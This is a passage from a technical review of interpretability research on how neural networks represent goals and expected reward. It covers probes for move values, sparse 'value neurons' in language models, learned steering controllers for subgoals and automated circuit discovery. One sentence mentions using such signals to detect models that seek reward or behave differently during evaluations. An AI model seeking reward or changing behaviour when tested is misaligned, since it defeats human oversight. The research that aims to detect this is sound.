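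Luo and colleagues' distance rule doesn't test for this, because it ignores obstacles. Their best evidence that the model does part of the computation comes from a harder test, on squares where known obstacles force a detour. A linear probe trained to predict the distance to the goal from every square on the board did much better on these squares than the distance rule. Whether an obstacle forces a detour depends on the positions of the obstacle, the square and the goal together, which a weighted sum of separate facts can't fully capture.

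Even so, the rule is a weak baseline on these squares. A detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so the rule is wrong by at least two steps on every square in this test. A probe could be more accurate just by adding a little distance near obstacles, without finding the shortest path.

The missing control is a linear predictor that is given the facts in the prompt directly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran one in a similar study, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, in which models played repeated two-player games and linear probes read facts about the game and the opponent from the activations. The predictor came close to the probes only for the opponent's strategy, which can be estimated by counting past moves. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which need non-linear calculations, while the probes did better.

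That is good evidence that the activations contain more than a copy of the prompt. It doesn't show that training produced the extra information, which would require a comparison with an untrained network. Luo and colleagues don't report that comparison or a control task with random labels.

Okcu and colleagues trained the same kind of value model on the same activations, once to predict the agent's own moves and once to predict the best moves. Its accuracy was 45.4% for the agent's moves and 96.0% for the best moves. The agent could be representing the best move but often not playing it. The gap could also arise because best moves follow a regular rule, while the agent's mistakes may not. If the activations identify the agent's position, the value model could learn that rule from the training labels and work out the best move itself.

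### Does the model really not use the values?

The evidence that the models fail to use the values has a similar weakness. Sobotka and colleagues found that in about 95% of games, the best response to the strategy read by the probe would have scored higher than the model's own play. They point out that this comparison doesn't depend on whether the probe has found the representation the model actually uses. It shows that the models play badly given what they could know. But the opponent's strategy is the one fact that the simple predictor could read nearly as well from the raw information, so a program that counted the opponent's moves and calculated the best response would probably reveal much the same gap without looking inside the model.

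Steering results are also inconclusive. Sobotka and colleagues pushed activations towards a different opponent's strategy, which shifted the models' play as expected in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, steering towards a particular move succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same rate as steering in a random direction. They warn that the information may still be used, since they tested only certain layers and kinds of edit.

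A more direct test would erase the value information and check whether the models' choices get worse. In Luo and colleagues' grid, this would mean removing from the activations everything a linear probe can use to rank the moves, while keeping the positions and obstacles as readable as possible. If the models still chose the best move as often as before, their correct choices must not have depended on the erased values. Worse choices would mean that the models had been using the values, but not reliably enough.

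## Selecting the neurons that carry expected reward in language models

The probes that Luo and colleagues trained on their grids and shops read a layer's whole residual stream, so they could show which layer carried the value of a move but not which part of that layer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) narrowed the search to single coordinates of the stream, which they call neurons. Their program ranks the coordinates, and fewer than 1% of them were enough to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly.

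They describe two kinds of neuron. The activations of value neurons predict the chance of success from the current state, meaning the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The activations of dopamine neurons predict the error in that expectation at each step. Dopamine neurons are named after neurons in the brain that fire more when an experience exceeds expectations and fall silent after a disappointment, as Mesa (2026) describes in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*.

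### Training each estimate on the next one

The reward r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value V(s) of a state is the probability that the model will end up with a correct answer if it continues from there. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate this value by temporal-difference learning, which pushes each estimate towards the one that follows it. While the model is writing, the temporal-difference error at step *t* is

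δ_t = γ × V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1))

Once the answer is complete, the final error is r − V(s_T), where s_T is the last state. The factor γ discounts later rewards, but Xu and colleagues set it to 0.99999, so it hardly matters. Here is an invented example with γ = 1, in steps of one paragraph (the value probe works one token at a time):

| Point in the answer | Estimated chance of success | Error |
|---|---|---|
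| Before the first paragraph | 0.3 | |
| After paragraph 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| After paragraph 2, which has the key idea | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| After paragraph 3, which has a slip | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| The answer turns out to be correct | 1 | +0.4 |

The errors add up to 0.7, the gap between the first estimate and the outcome. Even a perfect estimator makes errors like these because it can't predict which paragraphs will help, but its errors should average to zero over many answers.

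The probe takes all of one layer's activations at one token, passes them through 1,024 hidden units and outputs a single number. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors.

### Pruning the probe down to 1%

To rank the coordinates, the program adds up the absolute sizes of the 1,024 weights that connect each one to the probe's hidden units. It then removes the coordinates with the lowest totals and tests the probe on the rest, using activations from the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model goes on to answer correctly than to one it answers incorrectly, so guessing would score 0.5.

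Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. In layers 2 to 4, the AUC did not fall significantly even when only 1% of the coordinates (about 51 of 5,120) remained, both on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on harder competition problems (MATH500). They also report sparse value neurons in three other models, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters, and on tests of science, coding and following instructions.

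At the last token of the answer, the AUC of the predictions was mostly above 0.8 in four models, but the predictions are only moderately accurate before the model starts to answer. In one test before answering, a probe trained on MATH500 with Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.692 on GSM8K, while question length alone scored 0.661. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be how hard the question looks.

The ranking also relies on the probe's weights, which can be large even for uninformative coordinates, as in the earlier maze example. The pruning test partly addresses this problem by showing that the surviving coordinates predict success as a group, but it doesn't show that each one does. A large weight also doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution. A coordinate with a weight of 5 that varies by 0.1 changes the sum by 0.5, while one with a weight of 1 that varies by 10 changes it by 10.

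A flat curve shows that a few coordinates are enough, but the other 99% could contain the same information. Training a new probe on the discarded coordinates would test this. If the new probe did equally well, the information would be widespread, and the pruning would have selected only a small sample of it.

### The same coordinates in related models

If value neurons are a stable feature of a model, probes trained on different datasets should select similar sets of neurons. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. In layer 3 of the 14-billion-parameter model, the sets selected using GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC (the science questions) consistently overlapped more than expected by chance.

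They also compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. With 1% of neurons selected in each model, the base model's overlap with the two was 0.283 and 0.290, compared with 0.005 for random sets. An overlap of 0.283 means that two sets of 36 neurons have about 16, or 44%, in common. Many of the selected neurons were therefore already selected before the reinforcement learning.

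It is hard to judge whether 44% is high without knowing how much two probes trained on the same model would agree. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the selected neurons may differ between probes trained on different sets of answers.

### Looking for surprise in the activations

To select the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues measured how much each paragraph of an answer helped the model reach a correct result. They had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. The change in value from one paragraph to the next was the temporal-difference error. They then trained a second probe to predict this error from the average activations over the paragraph, using only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3.

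The predictions were fairly weak. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their rank correlation with the measured errors averaged 0.281 across all layers, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. The predictions were still useful for choosing between possible next steps. With the Llama model on GSM8K, picking steps by the probe's score gave 94.4% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for random picks and 92.8% for an existing method of scoring steps.

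The evidence for any single dopamine neuron is weaker. The main example is neuron 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model, whose activation peaks when the model reaches a key conclusion and dips when it makes a mistake. An earlier version of the paper ranked neurons by their highest smoothed activation in answers that unexpectedly succeeded, minus their lowest in answers that unexpectedly failed. The first number had to be positive and the second negative. But it had normalised each activation curve to average zero, so almost any curve would meet this requirement, and a neuron whose activation drifted slowly up and down at random could score highly. It would be better to compare a neuron's peaks in unexpected successes with its peaks in unexpected failures.

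### Setting the value neurons to zero

To test whether the value neurons affect behaviour, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and measured its accuracy on MATH500, which is normally 75.2%. In three separate comparisons, they zeroed random coordinates, the top coordinates from a probe trained to predict the next token, or coordinates chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations.

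| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

Zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy by 54.9 percentage points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 0.6. The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but perhaps not because they carry expected reward. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering a few neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities. The 1.2% accuracy after zeroing value neurons in layer 5 looks more like that kind of breakdown than the loss of an estimate of success. Reading the model's answers would show whether it was reasoning badly or writing nonsense.

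An ablation in the earlier version of the paper adds to this doubt. It used a probe that learned to predict the final reward directly, without temporal-difference learning. Zeroing this probe's top 1% of neurons lowered scores by only 8.8 points on average, far less than zeroing those of the temporal-difference probe, although both probes had learned to predict success. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that temporal-difference learning finds neurons more critical to reasoning. That may be right, but then the damage from zeroing a neuron isn't a good measure of how much information it carries about success.

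They also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. Accuracy hardly changed on two tests of factual recall, where it went from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. The model could therefore still answer questions after this edit.

But factual answers are also much shorter. Suppose the edit adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, whatever the task. A 70-step answer would then avoid such a mistake 49% of the time, and a three-step answer 97% of the time. A fairer comparison would use a long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying out a page of text.

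The random control has a weakness too, because randomly chosen coordinates may have much smaller activations, so zeroing them changes less. Xu and colleagues list this as a possible confound. They also tested several other groups of coordinates known for unusually large activations or influence. Zeroing the most damaging of these groups in layer 2 lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes activation size a less likely explanation, but a control that matched each value neuron to a coordinate with similar activations would be better.

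Such a control can overturn a promising result. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (2026) studied a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on maths, using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that compares two models. The features it found reappeared across training runs, but removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with removing random features matched for magnitude. Likewise, the overlap between Xu and colleagues' sets of value neurons is not evidence that the model uses those neurons to represent expected reward.

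In another test on the 14-billion-parameter model, they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, and neuron 1517 no longer peaked and dipped in the same places. Zeroing a random 20% made little difference. Since zeroing 1% can wreck a model's reasoning, zeroing the top 20% probably disrupts far more than a reward signal.

Resampling would be a better test than zeroing. A researcher could replace the value neurons' activations on one problem with those from another problem that has the same estimated chance of success, and check whether accuracy drops. Xu and colleagues call their intervention results preliminary. They credit Nell Watson with an independent replication that improved their understanding of the results, but don't report what it found.

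### Confidence or an objective?

Even if the value neurons do carry information about the chance of a correct answer, the model could have that information without aiming for correct answers. A student can often tell which exam questions they will get right, whether or not they care about the mark. The researchers also defined the reward in these experiments, by labelling correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0 when they trained the probe.

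Xu and colleagues' reason for expecting value neurons doesn't close this gap. They start from an idealised agent that balances reward against randomness in its choices. For such an agent, the probability π of action *a* in state *s* satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where Q is the value of taking the action and τ sets how random the choices are. A capable model, they suggest, may therefore encode values implicitly. But the choice depends only on the difference Q − V. If two actions have values of 0.9 and 0.8, the agent chooses between them with the same probabilities as if they were 0.2 and 0.1. An agent can choose well without representing how likely it is to succeed overall. To compare its options, it needs something more like the action values in the previous section.

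Separating confidence from an objective would take two kinds of evidence. First, the neurons should track the model's goal even when that goal is not to answer correctly. A researcher could ask a model to get multiple-choice questions wrong on purpose and read the value neurons after it has chosen. Their activation after a deliberate mistake should be low if they track correctness and high if they track success at the current goal. Tasks in which the experimenter decides what earns reward would also work. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had already reported temporal-difference learning in Llama 3 70B on reinforcement-learning tasks set in the prompt.

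*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) comes closer to this kind of test. The study trained language models in a maze where the rewards and punishments had no prior emotional meaning, then extracted one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. Steering with the punishment vector produced negative self-reports, and the vector aligned with negative emotions. The study concludes that reinforcement learning recruits an existing estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. This is better evidence of a signal tied to goals than a probe trained on correct answers provides, but it doesn't show that the model chooses actions to raise the estimate.

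That requires the second kind of evidence, a change in what the model chooses. For example, a researcher could offer a model two problems, ask it to pick the one it is more likely to solve, and raise the value neurons' activations while it reads the first. If the neurons inform the choice, the model should pick the first problem more often. The researcher could then ask for the problem it is more likely to fail. If the same edit makes the model pick the first problem less often, the neurons encode a belief about success, much as channel 55 appears to encode a belief about the cheese, and the objective is encoded elsewhere. If the model still picks the first problem more often, the neurons may be closer to a general preference.

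Xu and colleagues' experiments provide neither kind of evidence. They all measure success by correctness, and zeroing neurons tests the model's performance rather than its preferences. In the search experiment, an outside program picked the steps with the highest scores. Xu and colleagues suggest targeted steering as future work, and say these signals might also help detect models that seek reward or behave differently during evaluations. For now, the overlap between these value neurons and those in the base model fits the confidence reading slightly better, because the signal seems to exist before reinforcement learning has rewarded the model for correct answers.

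## Discovering subgoals without labels by learning to steer a network

A researcher must name a goal, such as the cheese, the blue key or a correct answer, before training a probe to find it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does part of the search without named goals. A program learns to steer a network and, in doing so, splits the network's behaviour into segments, each directed at one subgoal.

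### Learning from agents with unstated goals

The networks in this study are sequence models, which predict what comes next, as language models do, but their sequences consist of observations and actions instead of words. They are trained on recordings of agents carrying out tasks. The recordings show where each agent was and what it did, but not what it was trying to do.

The first environment is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, with four walls and eight coloured squares numbered 0 to 7. A task is a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The colours come in fixed pairs (0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7), and each pair is one subgoal. Every training task chains three subgoals, as in 0-1-4-5-2-3. The researchers calculated shortest paths to use as demonstrations.

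In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks around a 4-by-4 grid with four colours. Each colour is a subgoal by itself, and each training task again chains three subgoals. The ant moves by setting the forces on eight joints at each of up to 500 time steps, rather than by choosing "left" or "up", so reaching one colour takes many actions. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement-learning agent that completed about 80% of the training tasks.

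The test tasks are 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3 in the grid and 0-1-2-3 for the ant. They are harder than their length suggests because none of their transitions between subgoals appears in training. Across the 16 training tasks in each environment, each subgoal is only ever followed by one of two others, so a model that had only memorised which subgoal tends to come next would choose the wrong one at every transition.

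### Reading the current subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the agent's current subgoal from the residual stream. In a six-layer transformer trained on the grid world, accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. With four equally common subgoals, random guessing would score 25%. The probes could still predict the subgoal near the output, though less accurately in models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

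No observer could score 100% here, because an agent's first few moves towards red may also be the first few moves towards green. But 50% is lower than this uncertainty requires. Consider a program that only remembers the last colour the agent visited. After colour 0 the agent always goes to colour 1, so the program would be certain of the subgoal for the second half of every pair. For the first half it would have four candidates at the start of the task and two after that. If every leg of the journey takes about the same time, the program would be right about 71% of the time:

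(25% + 100% + 50% + 100% + 50% + 100%) / 6 ≈ 71%

So either no single layer encodes this simple fact, or one does in a form that a linear probe can't fully decode.

The probes also don't show how robust the signal is. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe can read it from ordinary inputs, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the parts of the input the feature depends on. The subgoal probes test only for weak decodability.

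### Steering with a matrix

To test whether they could control the subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a linear controller into one layer. At each time step it changes the residual stream *e* to

*e* + U*e*

where U is a matrix. A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the network is doing, but here the change depends on the current activations. In an invented example with two coordinates, the first is the pull towards red and the second the pull towards blue. The matrix for "go to blue" takes away half of the first coordinate and adds all of it to the second. Activations of (2, 1) become (1, 3), so blue now wins. Activations of (0, 1) stay as they are, since there is no pull towards red to redirect.

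At this stage the researchers still used labels. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained one matrix for each subgoal to improve the model's predictions of the demonstrated actions. When they switched between the matrices in new orders, the model could complete longer tasks than any in the training data. Longer pretraining and a moderate penalty on large weights each generally helped the matrices carry over to new tasks.

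The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal could still be read from much later layers. A likely reason is that a controller just before the output would have to compute the move itself. Going to blue means going left in one maze and up in another, and a single matrix can't compute a route. A controller in the middle only has to supply "blue", which later layers can combine with the layout. If the edit comes too early, the layers after it may overwrite the new subgoal with the one they infer from the agent's past moves.

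### The best layer to read and the best layer to control

Other kinds of model show a similar gap. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. The researchers trained probes to recognise an emotion in each layer, then added a vector for the emotion to one layer at a time and scored the text the model wrote.

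| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In the Qwen model, adding the vector for joy at the last layer, layer 27, raised the probability of joyful text by 0.02, the same as a random vector. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, and spreading it over four layers raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues' 26-fold figure compares the four-layer result with the last-layer result. Comparing layer 18 alone with the last layer gives about a sevenfold difference.

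Their explanation is that steering works when the model has formed a stable representation of the emotion but hasn't yet settled on a word. In the Qwen model, the word for the emotion entered the model's top 50 candidates at around layer 23, a few layers after the best place to steer. They turned this into a formula for the effect of steering at layer L:

effect(L) ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

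The first factor requires the emotion to be readable, and the second requires enough layers to remain. With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula found the best steering layer for Qwen but was off by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Two adjustable thresholds can easily be fitted to a single peak, so the Qwen and Phi-4 results are weak support for the formula. The MiniCPM miss is also hard to interpret, because steering that model at four layers together had no detectable effect on joy, and its peak at layer 19 may therefore be mostly noise.

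The gap between the best layers for probing and the best layers for steering isn't universal either. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) examined language models that generate text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage. In one model, probes did best at layer 8 but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In another, steering was much stronger at layers 8 to 10, where probing also worked well. The study suggests the training objective explains the difference. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the attention heads that best represent how far ahead a language model is looking are almost entirely different from those that control it.

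An edit can also fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a language model along a probe's weights at one layer changed the reading in that layer, but the effect disappeared a few layers later. Steering a range of layers carried the effect to the output. Arghal and colleagues had likewise failed to redirect GPT-OSS-20B in their text grids by patching a single layer. Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers succeed even though they act on only one layer, probably because they are trained for their effect on the model's actions, whereas a probe is trained for prediction.

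### Learning to steer without labels

The unsupervised method replaces the labelled matrices with a second network, the metacontroller, which produces the matrices itself. The sequence model's weights stay fixed. At each time step of a recording, the metacontroller does the following:

1. It summarises the sequence model's activations over the whole recording, including the part after the current step.
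2. It uses the summary to propose a code, which is a short list of eight numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. A switch computes a value β between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the proposed code to adopt.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code into a matrix U, which edits the middle layer.

The third step uses the rule

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × old code

When β is 0, the old code stays in use, and when β is 1, the proposed code replaces it. One code can therefore steer the model for many time steps.

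The metacontroller receives the future steps of each recording because an agent's goal often becomes clear only from where it ends up. The sequence model lacks this information, so the metacontroller's edits can improve the model's predictions. The switch uses only the past, so it can still work later, when no future steps are available.

Training minimises

prediction error + α × information in the proposed codes

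The prediction error is the average negative log probability assigned to the agent's actions. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of each proposed code is from a fixed standard distribution. For a code to carry information about the future, its distribution must differ from the standard one, and the penalty grows with the difference.

This penalty favours switching rarely. As an invented example, suppose that a code needs one number centred on 2 instead of 0, with the usual spread of 1. The divergence is then 2²/2 = 2. If the agent takes ten steps to reach red, sending "red" at every step adds up to a penalty of 20. Sending it once and holding it adds up to 2, because the switch ignores the other nine proposals, so they can stay at the standard distribution, where the divergence is 0. The penalty is therefore lowest when the metacontroller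 sends a new code only as the agent starts a new subgoal.

### How well the codes match the subgoals

The switch learned this pattern. In the published examples from both environments, β stays near 0 and jumps to nearly 1 when the agent moves on to its next subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match in the ant environment essentially perfect, but they show it only in a few plotted recordings and don't give an error rate. According to the PyPI page for *metacontroller pytorch*, an independent open-source version, the contributor Diego Calanzone replicated the segmentation in another grid world, BabyAI, but the page gives no numbers either.

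Finding when the subgoal changes is easier than finding a code that reliably produces a particular subgoal. To test the codes, the researchers ran the ant with random codes, noted which colour it reached, and saved the code that was active at the time. They then switched to a saved "go to blue" code at step 30 of new episodes, when the ant might already be walking towards something else. The ant's success rate in reaching the goal rose from 23% to 36%. In another test, they activated the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a sequence that never occurs in the training data. Success rose from 10% to 24%.

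These gains show that a code can keep its meaning in a new layout and at a new position in the sequence. But the ant still failed in most episodes. Some of the saved codes may have been poor, since the researchers sampled them at random and a code could be active when the ant reached blue by accident. Averaging many codes for the same colour, or picking the most reliable one, would show how much the steering could improve.

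### Why the base model has to stay frozen

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together, the switching pattern no longer reflected the subgoals. For most values of α, the metacontroller switched only once, at the very start. It could still achieve a low training loss because a single code can describe a whole three-part task, and a sequence model that is still being trained can learn to follow that code.

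Freezing the model limits what information the codes can usefully carry. The model has already learned to predict agents that pursue one subgoal at a time, so the metacontroller does best by supplying one subgoal at a time. The researchers varied α and plotted prediction error against the amount of information in the codes. With a frozen model, the error dropped sharply at the point where the switches lined up with the subgoals. The jointly trained versions had no such drop. Joint training began from random weights in the grid world, but it began from the pretrained model in the ant environment, so the drop was missing there because the pretrained weights were allowed to change.

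This is indirect evidence about the original network. If the same metacontroller finds subgoals only when the pretrained network is left unchanged, the division into subgoals probably reflects something the network had already learned, not just a bias of the metacontroller.

Language models may need a different objective. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, tried to discover which of several strategies a model was using on problems such as sorting a list or finding a path through a grid. Linear probes could read the strategy from the model's activations. Yet a standard objective of the same general kind left the code unused, because the model could already produce the right mix of answers without it. Leaving out some penalty terms, their analysis gives

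loss = uncertainty about the answer − (1 − β) × information the code adds

where β is now the weight on the cost of information, like α above. At β = 1 the second term vanishes, so an informative code saves exactly as much as it costs. Freezing the model wouldn't by itself solve this, since a metacontroller can always learn to output a matrix of zeros.

Altabaa and Lafferty got informative codes by giving more weight to words that were hard for the original model to predict, which tend to be where it commits to a strategy. But when they trained on several kinds of problem at once, the same code could stand for different strategies from one kind to another. A researcher who had learned that a code means "go to blue" in one setting would need to check its meaning again in the next.

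### Choosing subgoals instead of single actions

The discovered codes make it possible to train the model on the test tasks, which give a reward of 1 for completing the whole list and nothing for completing part of it. When the pretrained model sampled one action at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from and failed.

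Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a small policy to choose codes and kept everything else fixed, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. The policy replaces the part of the metacontroller that uses information from future steps. It picks a code, the decoder turns the code into a matrix, and the steered model acts until the switch triggers another choice.

Choosing codes makes lucky successes more common. In an idealised version of the grid task, a policy that picks one of four perfect codes at random has to be right six times in a row, which happens once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. It also makes successes easier to learn from. With a final reward R, the two methods update their policies in proportion to

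- R × (sum over all actions of the gradient of log probability)
- R × (sum over all chosen codes of the gradient of log probability)

For the ant, the first sum can have 500 terms and the second has about four. Each term adds noise, so the shorter sum shows more clearly which choices led to the reward.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. The researchers ran it 30 times in each, with three metacontrollers for each of ten pretrained models. None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million episodes. One alternative forced the metacontroller to send a new code at every step. It started with a fairly high success rate, so random codes were helping it explore, but it couldn't learn from its successes. The jointly trained version stayed close to zero, as did CompILE, an earlier method for dividing recordings into subgoals that doesn't use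 a pretrained model's activations.

These results are better evidence that the codes represent subgoals than the plots of switching times are, because a code that only marked the boundaries between subgoals would be no use for choosing the next one.

### What the program finds and what people supply

Training the metacontroller requires no subgoal labels, but people built the tasks from a few subgoals with sharp boundaries, and every agent in the recordings pursues exactly one subgoal at a time. The sequence models worked well with demonstrations that included random moves, but the metacontroller learned better codes when the researchers removed the randomness. Someone who wants both to answer an email and to finish a report may alternate between them or do a little of each, and it isn't clear how the switch would handle a recording like that.

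The researchers also had to choose α, because the subgoals appear only within a certain range of values. They chose the settings that later gave the best results in reinforcement learning, so the discovery depended partly on reward from the test task. They checked by hand whether the switches in the analysis of frozen models matched the subgoals. Each code is just eight numbers, so someone has to watch where the ant goes to learn what the code means. If a network had a goal that never showed in the recordings, training would not push the method to find a code for it, because training favors a code only when it improves predictions of recorded actions.

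The method finds ways to steer the network but doesn't identify the mechanism behind them. The matrix could be changing the network's own representation of the subgoal, or it could be pushing the later layers towards blue by a route they don't ordinarily use, as some edits did in Liu and Chen's experiments.

The subgoal probes could help tell these apart. A researcher could train a probe on a layer after the controller, using only unsteered recordings, and then apply it while the controller steers the ant to blue. If the probe predicts "blue", the controller has probably changed the record of the subgoal that the network itself uses. If the ant walks to blue while the probe still predicts "red", the controller is steering it in some other way. The researcher could also compare the steered activations with those from recordings in which the ant was already heading to blue.

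## Automated circuit discovery applied to a goal

Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers can send the simulated ant to blue, but they don't show which parts of the network get it there. Circuit discovery is the search for those parts and the connections between them. Programs now do much of this search, although researchers have mostly used them on language models completing short pieces of text, not on agents pursuing goals.

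### Three steps, one of them automatic

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described three steps that people had followed when they found circuits by hand:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it, and a metric that measures how strongly the network shows it.
2. Divide the network into parts, such as attention heads, and list the connections between them, called edges.
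3. Remove as many edges as possible without losing the behaviour.

One example uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model continues with a number above 17. The metric is the probability the model gives to endings above 17 minus the probability it gives to the rest. Each prompt also needs a corrupted version that gives the model no reason to prefer particular endings. Here, the corrupted version has a starting year that ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings.

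GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each reads from a residual stream that all the earlier ones have written to, so the model has about 32,000 connections, or edges. To remove an edge, a program runs the model on the original prompt but sends the corrupted prompt's activation along that edge. This is activation patching applied to a single connection instead of a whole component.

Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each part, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn. If G is the full network and H is the circuit so far, ACDC removes an edge for good when

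KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the war prompts, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which people had already found by hand.

When two units do the same job, the order in which ACDC tests them can determine which one it keeps. In the corridor example, suppose again that unit C is a copy of unit B, which tracks the lamp, and that the output uses whichever is larger. The lamp is on the right, and the corrupted activations come from a corridor with the lamp on the left. If ACDC tests B first, the output doesn't change, because C still holds +2, so ACDC removes B. Removing C then cuts the probability of going right from 0.88 to 0.12, a divergence of about 1.5, so ACDC keeps C. If ACDC had tested C first, it would have kept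 B instead. Testing each unit separately would have found neither. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing affected their results.

ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour, such as attention heads that lower the probability of the correct name in a sentence. The choice of patch appears to affect whether the search works. On two tiny transformers whose algorithms were known in advance, ACDC did badly when the researchers patched with corrupted activations but recovered both perfectly when they patched with zeros.

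### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the network again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects from a few passes, using gradients. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, write the estimate for the edge from part *i* to part *j* as

EAP(i, j) = (z′ᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂L/∂ψⱼ

Here zᵢ is the activation of the sending part on the original input, and z′ᵢ is its activation on the corrupted one. The second factor is the slope, or how quickly the metric L changes as the receiving part ψⱼ changes. The formula is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it treats the slope as constant over the whole change. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs, however many edges there are.

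That assumption can be badly wrong. In the original corridor, without the copy, changing unit B from +2 to −2 lowers the probability of going right by 0.76. The slope at +2 is 0.88 × 0.12, about 0.105, and B changes by −4, so EAP predicts a drop of only 0.42. The estimate is too low because the probability curve is much steeper in the middle than at +2.

The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over *m* blends of the corrupted input x′ and the original x:

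EAP-IG(i, j) = (z′ᵢ − zᵢ) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L/∂ψⱼ, with the slope taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

With four blends, B takes the values −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slopes there are 0.197, 0.250, 0.197 and 0.105, so the average is 0.187 and the predicted drop is 0.75. This takes *m* times as much compute as EAP.

Gradient estimates are more accurate in some networks than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with real patching in two robot-control models. In GR00T N1.7, the two methods ranked the layers almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In π0.5, the gradient method predicted that one kind of change, called "directional" in the paper, would have the largest positive effect, but real patching showed a negative effect.

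Scoring parts by how much they add directly to the output is a worse shortcut. *reward-lens* (2026) tested it on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For one pair of answers, the last layer's MLP made the largest direct contribution to the score, but the late MLPs that ranked highest had almost no effect when patched. The first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect. Even in a reward model, whose output is an explicit objective, the parts that contribute most directly to that output may not be the ones it depends on.

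### Training an agent to prune

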